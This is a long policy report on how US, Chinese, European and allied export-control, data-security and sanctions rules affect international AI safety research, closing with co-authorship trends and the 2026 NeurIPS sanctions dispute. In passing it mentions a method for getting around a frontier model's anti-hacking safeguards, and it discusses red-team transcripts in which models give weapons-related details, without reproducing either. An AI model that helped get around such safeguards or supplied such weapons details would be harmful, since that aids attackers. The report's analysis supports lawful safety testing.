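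The exclusion dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was gathering Western science from journals, conferences and visiting scholars. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication had contributed little to Soviet military gains compared with other channels. In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the directive, such results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to protect federally funded research should classify it.

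NSDD-189 directs government agencies, so a researcher cannot rely on it alone. Her legal protection comes from the export control regulations, which define fundamental research in nearly the same way. Funding agencies can still attach their own conditions to a grant, and sanctions law can complicate conferences and peer review.

The exclusion can place a greater legal burden on AI safety teams that are more careful about what they publish. A team can share its hacking test with anyone if it publishes the test, but may need a licence to send it abroad if it keeps the test private for safety reasons. The American lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that a company's confidential test results generally fall outside the exclusions in both sets of regulations. They add that a model trained entirely on public data can combine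 facts in ways nobody has published, and that the combination may count as new controlled information.

### What the lists cover

Most interpretability code and most tests of honesty or bias are probably on neither list. Weapons-related tests are more likely to contain something listed. The Commerce list includes proprietary knowledge of how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or the toxin ricin, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. It also includes some software for breaking into computers and the knowledge needed to develop it. The rules exempt reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, and exchanging information needed to respond to a cyber incident. The British researcher's hacking test could fall under these entries if it contains working attack tools, but her warning to the maintainers of a faulty program should not.

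Private material that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but is not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. It can go to most foreign recipients without a licence.

The ITAR are stricter in almost every respect:

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Civilian items with possible military uses | Weapons, including biological agents modified for military purposes |
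| Research exclusion | Research that its authors intend to publish and are free to | Research at accredited American universities whose results are ordinarily published |
| Showing controlled knowledge to a foreigner in the US counts as an export to | The country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every country where they hold or have held citizenship, or hold permanent residency |
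| Close allies | Often no licence needed | Licence nearly always needed for biological weapons data |
| China | Depends on the item, recipient and use | The State Department's policy is to refuse |

The ITAR also cover "defence services", so an American who helps a foreigner design or operate a weapon needs authorisation even if she uses only public information. The State Department has maintained that an author needs permission before putting ITAR technical data into the public domain, so she cannot post it online first and then claim that it is public.

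### Recipients and deemed exports

US law treats the release of controlled knowledge to a foreign person inside the country as an export, which the regulations call a deemed export. For example, an American evaluator in Washington who shows controlled knowledge to a Canadian colleague has exported it to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so export control lets a Chinese scientist with a green card see whatever it lets her American colleagues see.

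Letting someone read source code, or explaining it to them, can count as a release. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access technology is not a release either. So giving a Chinese visitor the password to a shared folder is probably not a release if the visitor never opens the files.

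The most important check for a recipient abroad is whether they are on the Entity List. Each entry states which items need a licence. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 material, but some are narrower, so a researcher has to read the entry itself.

Before September 2025, these restrictions applied to a legally separate subsidiary of a listed organisation only if the subsidiary was itself listed. That month BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends them to any foreign entity that listed parties own by half or more. Their shares are added together, so a start-up owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another would fall under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains. The rule would not cover a company that listed parties control only through board seats.

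BIS then stayed the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The United States had agreed to the stay in return for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On the day the stay was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the rule itself unchanged, so the restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

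If they return, they will affect university spin-offs and corporate AI laboratories more than Chinese public universities, which belong to the state and have no listed shareholders. A researcher working with a start-up would have to find out who owns it, and Chinese ownership records can be hard for an outsider to follow.

### Military use and weapons work

The military end-use rule applies even to recipients who are not on the Entity List. For China, it requires a licence for specified items, many of them ordinary electronics and software, if the exporter knows they are for a military use or user. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. Military users include the armed forces and can also include organisations whose work supports the military. A related rule on military intelligence covers everything subject to the EAR.

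Military-civil fusion makes these rules hard to apply to universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, has won AI contracts from the PLA. An American who knows this and sends private code to a colleague at its medical school has some reason to think about military use, but the contracts may have nothing to do with that colleague. She would have to ask about his department, his funding and who else can open the files, and keep a record of the answers.

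A separate rule bars US persons from knowingly supporting certain activities anywhere in the world without a licence. These include work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, work on missiles, and work for some foreign military-intelligence bodies. The rule applies even if no controlled item changes hands. For biological weapons, it covers any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" their design, development or production.

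Bloomfield and colleagues see a problem for evaluators. If an American safety researcher gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon, a literal reading of "assist" might seem to cover this. They argue that it should not, since testing a model is quite different from developing a weapon, but BIS has not said so explicitly and a violation can mean prison.

### An interpretability paper for open publication

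A team at an American university has found how language models keep track of a long argument and plans to publish the paper and code next month. One co-author works at a Chinese university on the Entity List. The team can send him the draft because section 734.7 covers manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors intending to publish them. The results and code meet the conditions for fundamental research as long as nobody can veto publication. The Entity List's licence requirements apply only to items subject to the EAR, so his university's listing does not change this.

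The answer would change if the team's sponsor could block the paper, or if the team wanted to include a private tool it never meant to release. If the Chinese co-author asked for help adapting the method to a torpedo's guidance system, the team would still be free to share the paper, but giving that help could be a defence service.

### Unpublished code for a listed university

If an American evaluator builds elicitation tools for hacking tests and decides not to publish them, neither exclusion applies when she shares them with a colleague at a listed Chinese university.

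The tools might be on the Commerce list if they operate software for breaking into computers. If they only feed tasks to a model and record its answers, they are probably EAR99. For most listed universities she would need a licence either way, and BIS often presumes refusal. Sending the files to the colleague's personal email address would not avoid this requirement, because he would still be receiving them for his work at the university.

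She could lawfully publish a harmless version of the tools and let him download it like anyone else. She could also run the test herself and publish the scores. If the tools are private because they would help attackers, publishing them to avoid the licence would make the danger worse.

### Biological transcripts in a shared office

An American company in San Francisco has tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. A British specialist at the same office wants to read the transcripts. If she has US permanent residence, she can read them. Otherwise, showing them to her counts as an export to Britain, known as a "deemed export".

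The transcripts are confidential and unpublished, so the rules that apply depend on what each one contains. A transcript in which the model refuses every request probably contains no controlled information, and one that only repeats a textbook would contain none. If the model gave private or new details about producing ricin, the EAR would apply. However, Britain belongs to the Australia Group, a 43-member arrangement to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and certain biological technologies can go to its members without a licence. If the transcript explains how to weaponise anthrax, the ITAR may apply. The ITAR exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents, so the company would need the State Department's permission before sharing it.

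The company can sort old transcripts by content before showing them to her, but it can't do this when she questions the model live, because a conversation that starts with ricin might move on to anthrax. It would need permission for the most sensitive answer it thought the model might give, or would have to exclude her from the session.

The company would probably need an EAR licence to share the ricin transcript with a Chinese specialist who lacks permanent residence, and the State Department would almost certainly refuse to license sharing the anthrax transcript. The same problem would arise under the ITAR with a British citizen who used to hold Chinese citizenship, because past citizenships count.

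### Do the rules obstruct safety tests?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that US export rules obstruct weapons-related tests of AI models. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and the UK's AISI is among the evaluators that work with American companies. A single test can require authorisations from two agencies for several people, and each can take a month or more, while companies want to finish testing in weeks. A company can then delay its model's release, use only American testers and get a worse test, or risk breaking the law. Repairing a model's safeguards after the test may involve further exports.

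OpenAI had raised the same problem in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025. Bloomfield and colleagues report that OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences.

The lawyers propose narrower remedies. They want both agencies to publish guidance that confirms genuine evaluations need no licence under the rule on US persons' activities, explains how to choose the right licence, and guarantees response times. They also propose safe harbours, exceptions that would let approved organisations test with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. These organisations might have to screen staff, keep records for the government, accept audits, and choose their specialists from a list of low-risk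 countries.

The legal analysis is persuasive, but the article names no test that a company delayed or abandoned because of these rules, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. Existing rules already ease some of the difficulty, since the Australia Group route covers many British and Canadian experts and both agencies can grant named people authorisations that last several years. The difficulty is most serious for ITAR data and for specialists from countries outside the group, including China. A safe harbour limited to low-risk countries would help American companies work with British evaluators, but not with Chinese ones.

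If a public model gave controlled biological knowledge to a foreign user, its developer might be responsible for an unlicensed export. Bloomfield and colleagues think this risk gives companies a reason to test what their models reveal before releasing them, provided the testing itself is legal.

Neither agency appears to have publicly answered the proposals by December 2026. Commerce's most prominent action on frontier models since then temporarily made it harder for foreign specialists to test the models.

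### From model weights to model access

The Biden administration tried in its last days to control the export of weights, a model's trained parameters. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export-control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Published weights were exempt. The law firm Perkins Coie explained that the rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing than needed to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The entry also exempted some deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in favoured countries such as Australia and Canada.

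Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. More than a year later the rule was still in the regulations, although BIS was not enforcing it, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). Several commentators had treated it as gone. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reported that BIS removed it, along with 4E091, in a new rule on chips. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

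Weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the Commerce Control List, but private weights are probably still subject to the EAR, like other unpublished software and technology. A company could not send them to a Chinese university on the Entity List without a licence. Weights that anyone can download are public, so a researcher does not need a licence to discuss them with a Chinese colleague.

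A harder question is whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it when the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Commerce Department acted as if it did on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A law-firm note, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export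 controls against a particular frontier model.

The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

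The order directly affected safety work. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with AISI before release. Read literally, the order would have required a licence for AISI's British staff to continue that testing.

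Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and Tech Policy Press reported that their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

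The withdrawal left open whether access to a model counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's essay argues that it does not, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on large numbers of another model's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but a court may now never have to decide the question.

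Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory that is harder to dismiss, under which Commerce could treat particular answers from a model as exports. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology whether they came from a person or a model, and the user plainly receives them. On this theory, a Chinese colleague could ask a hosted American model about its reasoning errors, but not work through a set of questions about weapons production.

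In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill had not become law by November. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, but its November rule restricts remote access to large numbers of advanced chips by companies headquartered in China. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports all of the rule.

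The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A joint safety test would rarely need that many, so the rule should seldom affect one directly. But it makes BIS's older advice on cloud services less safe to rely on when giving a Chinese colleague a login to a private American model. An American developer planning such a test would be wise to ask BIS in writing first, and to plan how to continue without the colleague if another letter arrives.

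## What do China, Europe and other governments restrict?

The British researcher's Chinese colleague must also follow Chinese law. If he runs her hacking test on a Chinese model and wants to send her the transcripts, China's rules on exports, data and state secrets may all apply. A draft from October 2026 would extend the export rules to leading AI models and some hacking tools. Britain, the European Union and many of their allies start from a shared list of military and dual-use items, and each adds its own rules.

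### China's export rules

China controls exports under two systems. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items and related technical data. Its wording also covers Chinese citizens or organisations giving controlled items to foreigners, apparently even inside China.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) uses this law to name foreign organisations that may not receive Chinese dual-use items. In June 2026 it named ten American organisations (Xinhua, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026) and 20 Japanese ones, including a research body, the National Institute for Defense Studies (MOFCOM, 2026). In July it named 14 from the EU (Shenzhen government trade bulletin, 2026). An ordinary safety paper is not a dual-use item, so these listings would rarely stop a Chinese researcher from sending one to a listed organisation.

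The second system, which matters more for AI, is a catalogue of technologies that are either banned from export ("prohibited") or need an export licence ("restricted"). Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

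On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November, and the changes were still only a proposal in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary published five days later. Several of the AI entries cover things that safety researchers build or study:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection (prohibited if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems)
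- AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities (restricted above set benchmarks)
- deepfake detectors with at least 98 percent accuracy and recall, recall being the share of fakes they catch (restricted)
- agent technology for planning, using tools and coordinating several agents (restricted above set thresholds)
- the core technology of the most advanced models, including weights, source code and architecture (restricted)

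A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure the United States used in its withdrawn rule on model weights. No released Chinese model had reached that figure by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The second condition, at least 2 trillion parameters, already covers four Chinese models. The third is a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety, so a Chinese developer could need an export licence because its model ranked among the safest in the world. The draft does not specify whose rankings count.

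### What the draft leaves open

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry promises easier treatment, such as automatic licences, for restricted AI technology that is not yet public if the exporter is releasing it as open source, doing joint research that uses foreign resources, or helping to write international standards. A safety project with a British university might qualify as joint research, though the ministry has not published all the details.

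The draft also treats using a model differently from receiving it. Xie and Huang (2026) reported for Xinhua that the ministry does not consider it a technology export to let foreigners query a restricted model through an online interface. Installing the model on computers abroad does count as an export, although a developer that uses its own overseas cloud may get an automatic licence. The simplest legal route for a foreign evaluator would therefore be to send questions to a model that stays in China, but they would pass through the developer's servers.

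The proposed bans and licences are not yet in force, but since 16 October exporters have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign party take control of it. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers published by ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The ministry's form includes a question about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a company. An email between two academics might also fit the description.

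Registration has not stopped open releases so far. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had both registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to a state broadcaster's account cited by ITHome. But both are well-known companies with lawyers, so their experience is a poor guide to how a single professor would fare. The state broadcaster also had an interest in reporting that the system worked.

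Officials had considered going further. Over the summer the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open. According to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, the talks also covered unreleased models. One source said officials had also discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. If they do this, a Chinese researcher who sends a colleague abroad unpublished details of his employer's model could face criminal charges as well as a licensing problem.

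### Data, secrets and what a Chinese researcher could send

China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives extra protection to "important data", which the country's internet regulator defines broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Anyone sending such data abroad must first pass a government security assessment. Rules issued in March 2024 exempt data shared in academic cooperation from this procedure if it contains no important data or personal information. Most test scores would qualify, but records of real users' conversations might not.

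The catalogue adds a separate check on models. A company that trains a model in China on important data may need a licence to send the weights abroad, even if the data stays in China, according to the Beijing law firm JT&N (2026). The draft makes an exception if important data is no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions, including that the model does not reproduce the important data. It makes another exception for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. A developer that relies on either exception still has to check the thresholds for advanced models.

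The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, is harder to plan for because a researcher outside the government may not know that a record is protected. The law requires state bodies to protect both state secrets and "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if disclosed. The risk of unknowingly disclosing protected information is greatest for incident data, since a record of an AI failure on a ministry's network could reveal how the network is built.

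The table applies these rules to things the Chinese colleague might want to send. The last column is an interpretation of the rules and the draft, since Chinese authorities have not decided such cases.

| What he wants to send | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper or benchmark | Public-domain exemption | He can send it |
| Total scores from the hacking test | Data rules | He can usually send them |
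| Transcripts of a model finding software flaws | Catalogue, and a rule against giving undisclosed flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker | He may have to register, and should remove any unrepaired flaw |
| Saved copies of a leading model for interpretability work | Catalogue | He must register if he licenses their use abroad, and would later need a licence, perhaps an automatic one |
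| Customers' conversations from an incident | Data and privacy law | He should remove personal details or follow the data-export procedure |
| Records of a failure on a government network | State Secrets Law | He should not send them without official approval |

### The Manus order

China can also use its investment rules to keep AI technology from foreign owners. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency prohibited the $2 billion purchase and told the parties to withdraw, in a statement that did not name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls the ban probably the first publicly reported one on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under the country's 2021 security-review rules.

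The planning agency gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny infers that a company that moves abroad remains subject to Chinese scrutiny if its core technology, founders or research facilities have ties to the mainland. The order concerned ownership, so it would not apply to a professor who emails a test result. It matters more to a researcher who moves from a Chinese laboratory to one in London with unpublished code, because the authorities may still regard the code as Chinese technology. By July, Chinese officials were also investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law.

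Chinese authorities had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The case involves only two people in a dispute over one company, so it does not establish that China has a general travel ban on AI staff. Still, a safety researcher under the same restriction could not attend closed workshops abroad, where people often discuss what they won't put in an email.

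### The shared list and its tests

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, not including China, on which conventional weapons and dual-use items to control. It is not directly binding, but members write its lists into their own laws. AI algorithms, training data and models can count as either software or technology under these lists, according to a SIPRI backgrounder by Kolja Brockmann.

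Software needs a licence if a control list specifically describes it. It can also need one if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. For example, a program that gives a controlled radar a particular function could meet this test.

Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as plans, formulae, instructions or expert help. It needs a licence only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach or exceed its controlled performance, characteristics or functions, so information that merely helps does not need one. The arrangement generally exempts public-domain information, basic scientific research, and software that anyone can buy without restriction.

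The Wassenaar Arrangement's exemption for basic research covers only work done mainly to understand fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The American exemption is broader and also covers applied work. Under Wassenaar, an interpretability study might be exempt, but a tool for stopping an AI agent from escaping its test environment probably would not be until someone published it.

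SIPRI finds these tests hard to apply to AI because they depend on a link between software or information and a particular controlled product. A basic learning algorithm can train a translation program or a missile seeker, so it is rarely "required" for either. Training data is easier to connect to a purpose once people have selected and labelled it. A finished model may be highly specific or a general product that an army can buy off the shelf.

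Arms makers often collect and label their own data, which makes some cases easier to classify. However, governments interpret the tests differently and struggle to detect electronic transfers, and some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. SIPRI also notes that states have not agreed which military and security uses of AI deserve the strictest control. It suggests that they publish clearer guidance and add particularly sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, to control lists. Adding an entry to the Wassenaar list requires the agreement of every member, including Russia.

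The British researcher's team might write a safety tool that warns people when an image or sound recognition model receives something unlike its training data. The tool would work with any such model, and the team would keep it private. It would probably need no licence under the list, because it is not specially designed for a weapon and no weapon requires it to reach its controlled performance. If the team retuned it with labelled sonar recordings so that a naval drone could identify submarines, the new version would probably count as software modified for a military item. The recordings might also count as required technology if the drone could not reach its controlled performance without them.

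If the team instead tunes the tool on similar recordings to help a port authority track ferries, it has designed nothing for a weapon. Yet the navy might gain almost as much from this version as from the military one. The Wassenaar tests depend mostly on what the tool was made for, so they can miss civilian work that helps a military in this way.

### The EU's catch-all clauses

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation includes the Wassenaar items in its list and treats sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU as an export. It also has catch-all clauses, which let governments control unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence if an authority tells them that such an item may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to missiles that could deliver them. Exporters who know of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether they need a licence.

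Another clause covers military use in a country under an arms embargo. European leaders announced an embargo on China in 1989, but the regulation counts only embargoes imposed by a formal decision of the EU's Council, the UN Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe. The clause therefore probably does not cover China. Even though the naval laboratory downstairs might use the general warning tool, a French researcher could then send it to the Chinese colleague without a licence, unless another clause or a French national control required one.

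Another clause covers unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The regulation defines these tools as ones designed for covert surveillance, so a safety program that scans chatbot conversations for dangerous requests would not normally count, though a version adapted to monitor people secretly could.

### Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia

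Export law usually controls what researchers send, but Britain also vets some of the people who come to work with them. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign postgraduates and researchers, including Chinese citizens, need a certificate before they start work in sensitive technical fields. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other partners are exempt. If the Chinese colleague spent a year in the British researcher's laboratory, he might need a certificate even if he worked only on published material.

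Britain has also closed part of the gap left by the EU's rules. In 2022 it added China to the countries covered by its military end-use control, so the government can require a licence for unlisted software that may be going to a Chinese military user.

Canada's distinctive rule restricts research grants. Since 2024, its federal research councils have refused to fund work that would advance a sensitive technology, including AI, if anyone on the project has ties to an institution on a published list. The first list named more than 100 institutions, most of them Chinese. The rule applies even if the researchers export nothing and plan to publish their results. It does not cover projects that only use AI, so a Canadian applicant may have to explain whether a new safety test advances AI or only measures it.

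Japan changed its rules on technology transfers within the country in 2022. Giving controlled technology to a resident can now require a licence if that person is under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government provides at least a quarter of their income or directs their work. This applies to Japanese citizens too. Sharing a file with a Japanese professor who receives a large salary from the Chinese government could therefore require a licence, while sharing it with a Chinese colleague without such ties might not.

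Australia's 2024 amendments to its Defence Trade Controls Act made it an offence to supply controlled technology within Australia to certain foreign persons without a permit. Australian permanent residents do not count as foreign, and the law exempts citizens of listed friendly countries. It also has an exception for fundamental research. A Sydney laboratory could therefore show a controlled part of a private hacking test to a British visitor without a permit, but might need one to show it to a Chinese visitor.

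### A team in three countries

Suppose the British researcher, her Chinese colleague and a partner in Toronto want to build a new private test of whether AI can find software flaws. The British government may want to know about possible military use before she sends code to China. The Toronto partner may lose a federal grant if the Chinese colleague's university is on Canada's funding list. The Chinese colleague may have to register before he licenses his part of the test for use abroad, and he may need a licence once China adopts the new catalogue.

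The team can send a file only if every government whose rules cover it allows the transfer. A British licence would not help if China refused to let the colleague send his part. The team could still share published methods, and each member could test locally available models and exchange scores. Publishing the whole test would remove most of the export questions in all three countries, but it would not satisfy the Canadian funding rule, and it would give attackers the same tools the team has.

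Following the strictest rule sometimes fails because two governments demand opposite things. A British licensing officer may ask a researcher which parts of her colleague's Chinese university work for the navy and who can open the files. If the answer is a state secret, the colleague commits an offence by giving it, but the researcher may not get her licence without it. A foreign investigator might later ask for the project's records, but China's Data Security Law forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval.

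China also objects to some foreign investigations under a regulation against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. On 19 August 2026 its justice ministry applied this regulation to the EU's methods of investigating the retailer JD.com, according to a later issue of the Shenzhen trade bulletin (2026). That dispute concerned subsidies, and an academic team is much less likely to attract such attention. The three researchers can reduce the risk by keeping separate records in each country and agreeing in advance which records each of them may have to show a regulator.

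## How much scientific collaboration continues?

Chinese and American researchers still write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. However, they write fewer than the two countries' research output would predict, and by one count their collaboration peaked in 2019. The best counts stop before 2023 and most cover AI in general, so nobody can say with much confidence how much joint safety research goes on today.

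### What the counts of joint papers show

Bucknall and colleagues charted the foreign co-authors of American researchers on AI safety papers. A large majority of American safety research had no foreign co-author. Among the papers that did, China overtook Britain as the largest source of co-authors in 2017 and remained so through 2022. The chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it does not cover the most recent disputes. It also counts a paper with American, British and Chinese authors once for Britain and once for China, so the national shares overlap.

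*Whose fairness?* (2026), a newer count that covers only research on bias in AI, found 389 papers with American authors. Of these, 29 had a British co-author, 17 a Canadian, 14 a German and 13 a Chinese one. China came fourth, with about 3 percent of the American papers. The differences between Canada, Germany and China are too small to mean much, but Britain's lead is clear. China's importance as a partner may depend heavily on the area of safety research.

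Raw counts also mislead because two countries that publish a great deal will share many papers even if their researchers tend to avoid working together. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to correct for this. They took almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and linked countries whose researchers had written papers together. They then generated random versions of the network in which each country kept, on average, the same number of collaborations and partner countries. If two countries share more papers than they do in the random networks, something other than those totals is leading them to collaborate more.

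The study expresses the gap as a z-score, which is the actual number of joint papers minus the expected number, divided by how much that number varies across the random networks (the standard deviation). For example, if two hypothetical countries wrote 850 joint papers against an expected 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50, their z-score would be −3. If they later wrote 2,600 against an expected 3,000, with a standard deviation of 80, it would be −5. Their joint papers would have tripled but fallen further below the number expected from their output.

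Gallo and colleagues found this pattern between the United States and China from 2000 to 2021. Joint papers and mutual citations both increased, but both fell further below the expected level. Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both. By these figures, the British researcher's collaboration with a Chinese colleague runs against her country's trend, while a similar collaboration by her partner in Toronto would fit Canada's.

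The divergence began well before the recent American restrictions, so they cannot explain all of it, though they may have made it worse. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. The cause is hard to isolate because 2019 was also the last year before the pandemic stopped most academic travel.

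If the decline continues, both countries may lose good research. Evans, Rahwan and colleagues studied more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers, and gave their main finding in the title, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. Part of that advantage could come from selection, since scientists who find partners in the other country despite political tension may already be unusually good.

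### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main places where AI researchers publish, briefly excluded far more Chinese researchers than American law required. Its foundation is based in California. The year before, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China.

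In the handbook for its 2026 meeting, published on 23 March, NeurIPS said it could not accept papers from "Specially Designated Nationals" (people and organisations whose assets the US government has blocked) or anyone affiliated with them. But the handbook linked to a search tool that also covers other sanctions lists, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explained. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that NeurIPS was closed to companies such as Huawei, a former sponsor, and the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters reported the policy as a ban on both.

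Chinese scientific bodies reacted within two days. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation did much the same the next day. Some foreigners also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced that she would not review papers for the conference that year.

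On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, withdrew its support for NeurIPS. CAST's *Statement* (2026) said it would no longer fund travel to the conference or count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters.

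NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still bars Specially Designated Nationals and their affiliates, because reviewing, editing or publishing their papers would count as providing them with a service. It accepts papers from institutions that appear only on the other lists. Some of those lists impose narrow restrictions, such as a ban on Americans buying a company's shares, which has nothing to do with reviewing its research. The corrected page also wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

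The reversal did not fully restore relations, as CAST kept its measures in place. The China Computer Federation accepted the explanation, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*, which relays reporting by *Nature*. Dagens adds that the federation did not join the boycott, but it had called for one on 25 March, so it more likely dropped the call once NeurIPS changed the rule.

CAST's measures still allow Chinese researchers to submit papers to NeurIPS, and CAST says it will recognise the academic influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese learned societies have assessed fairly. But a young scientist who needs grants might not want to risk submitting. A Chinese researcher who had helped to run the NeurIPS review process told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear that a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. He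 also said that CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive.

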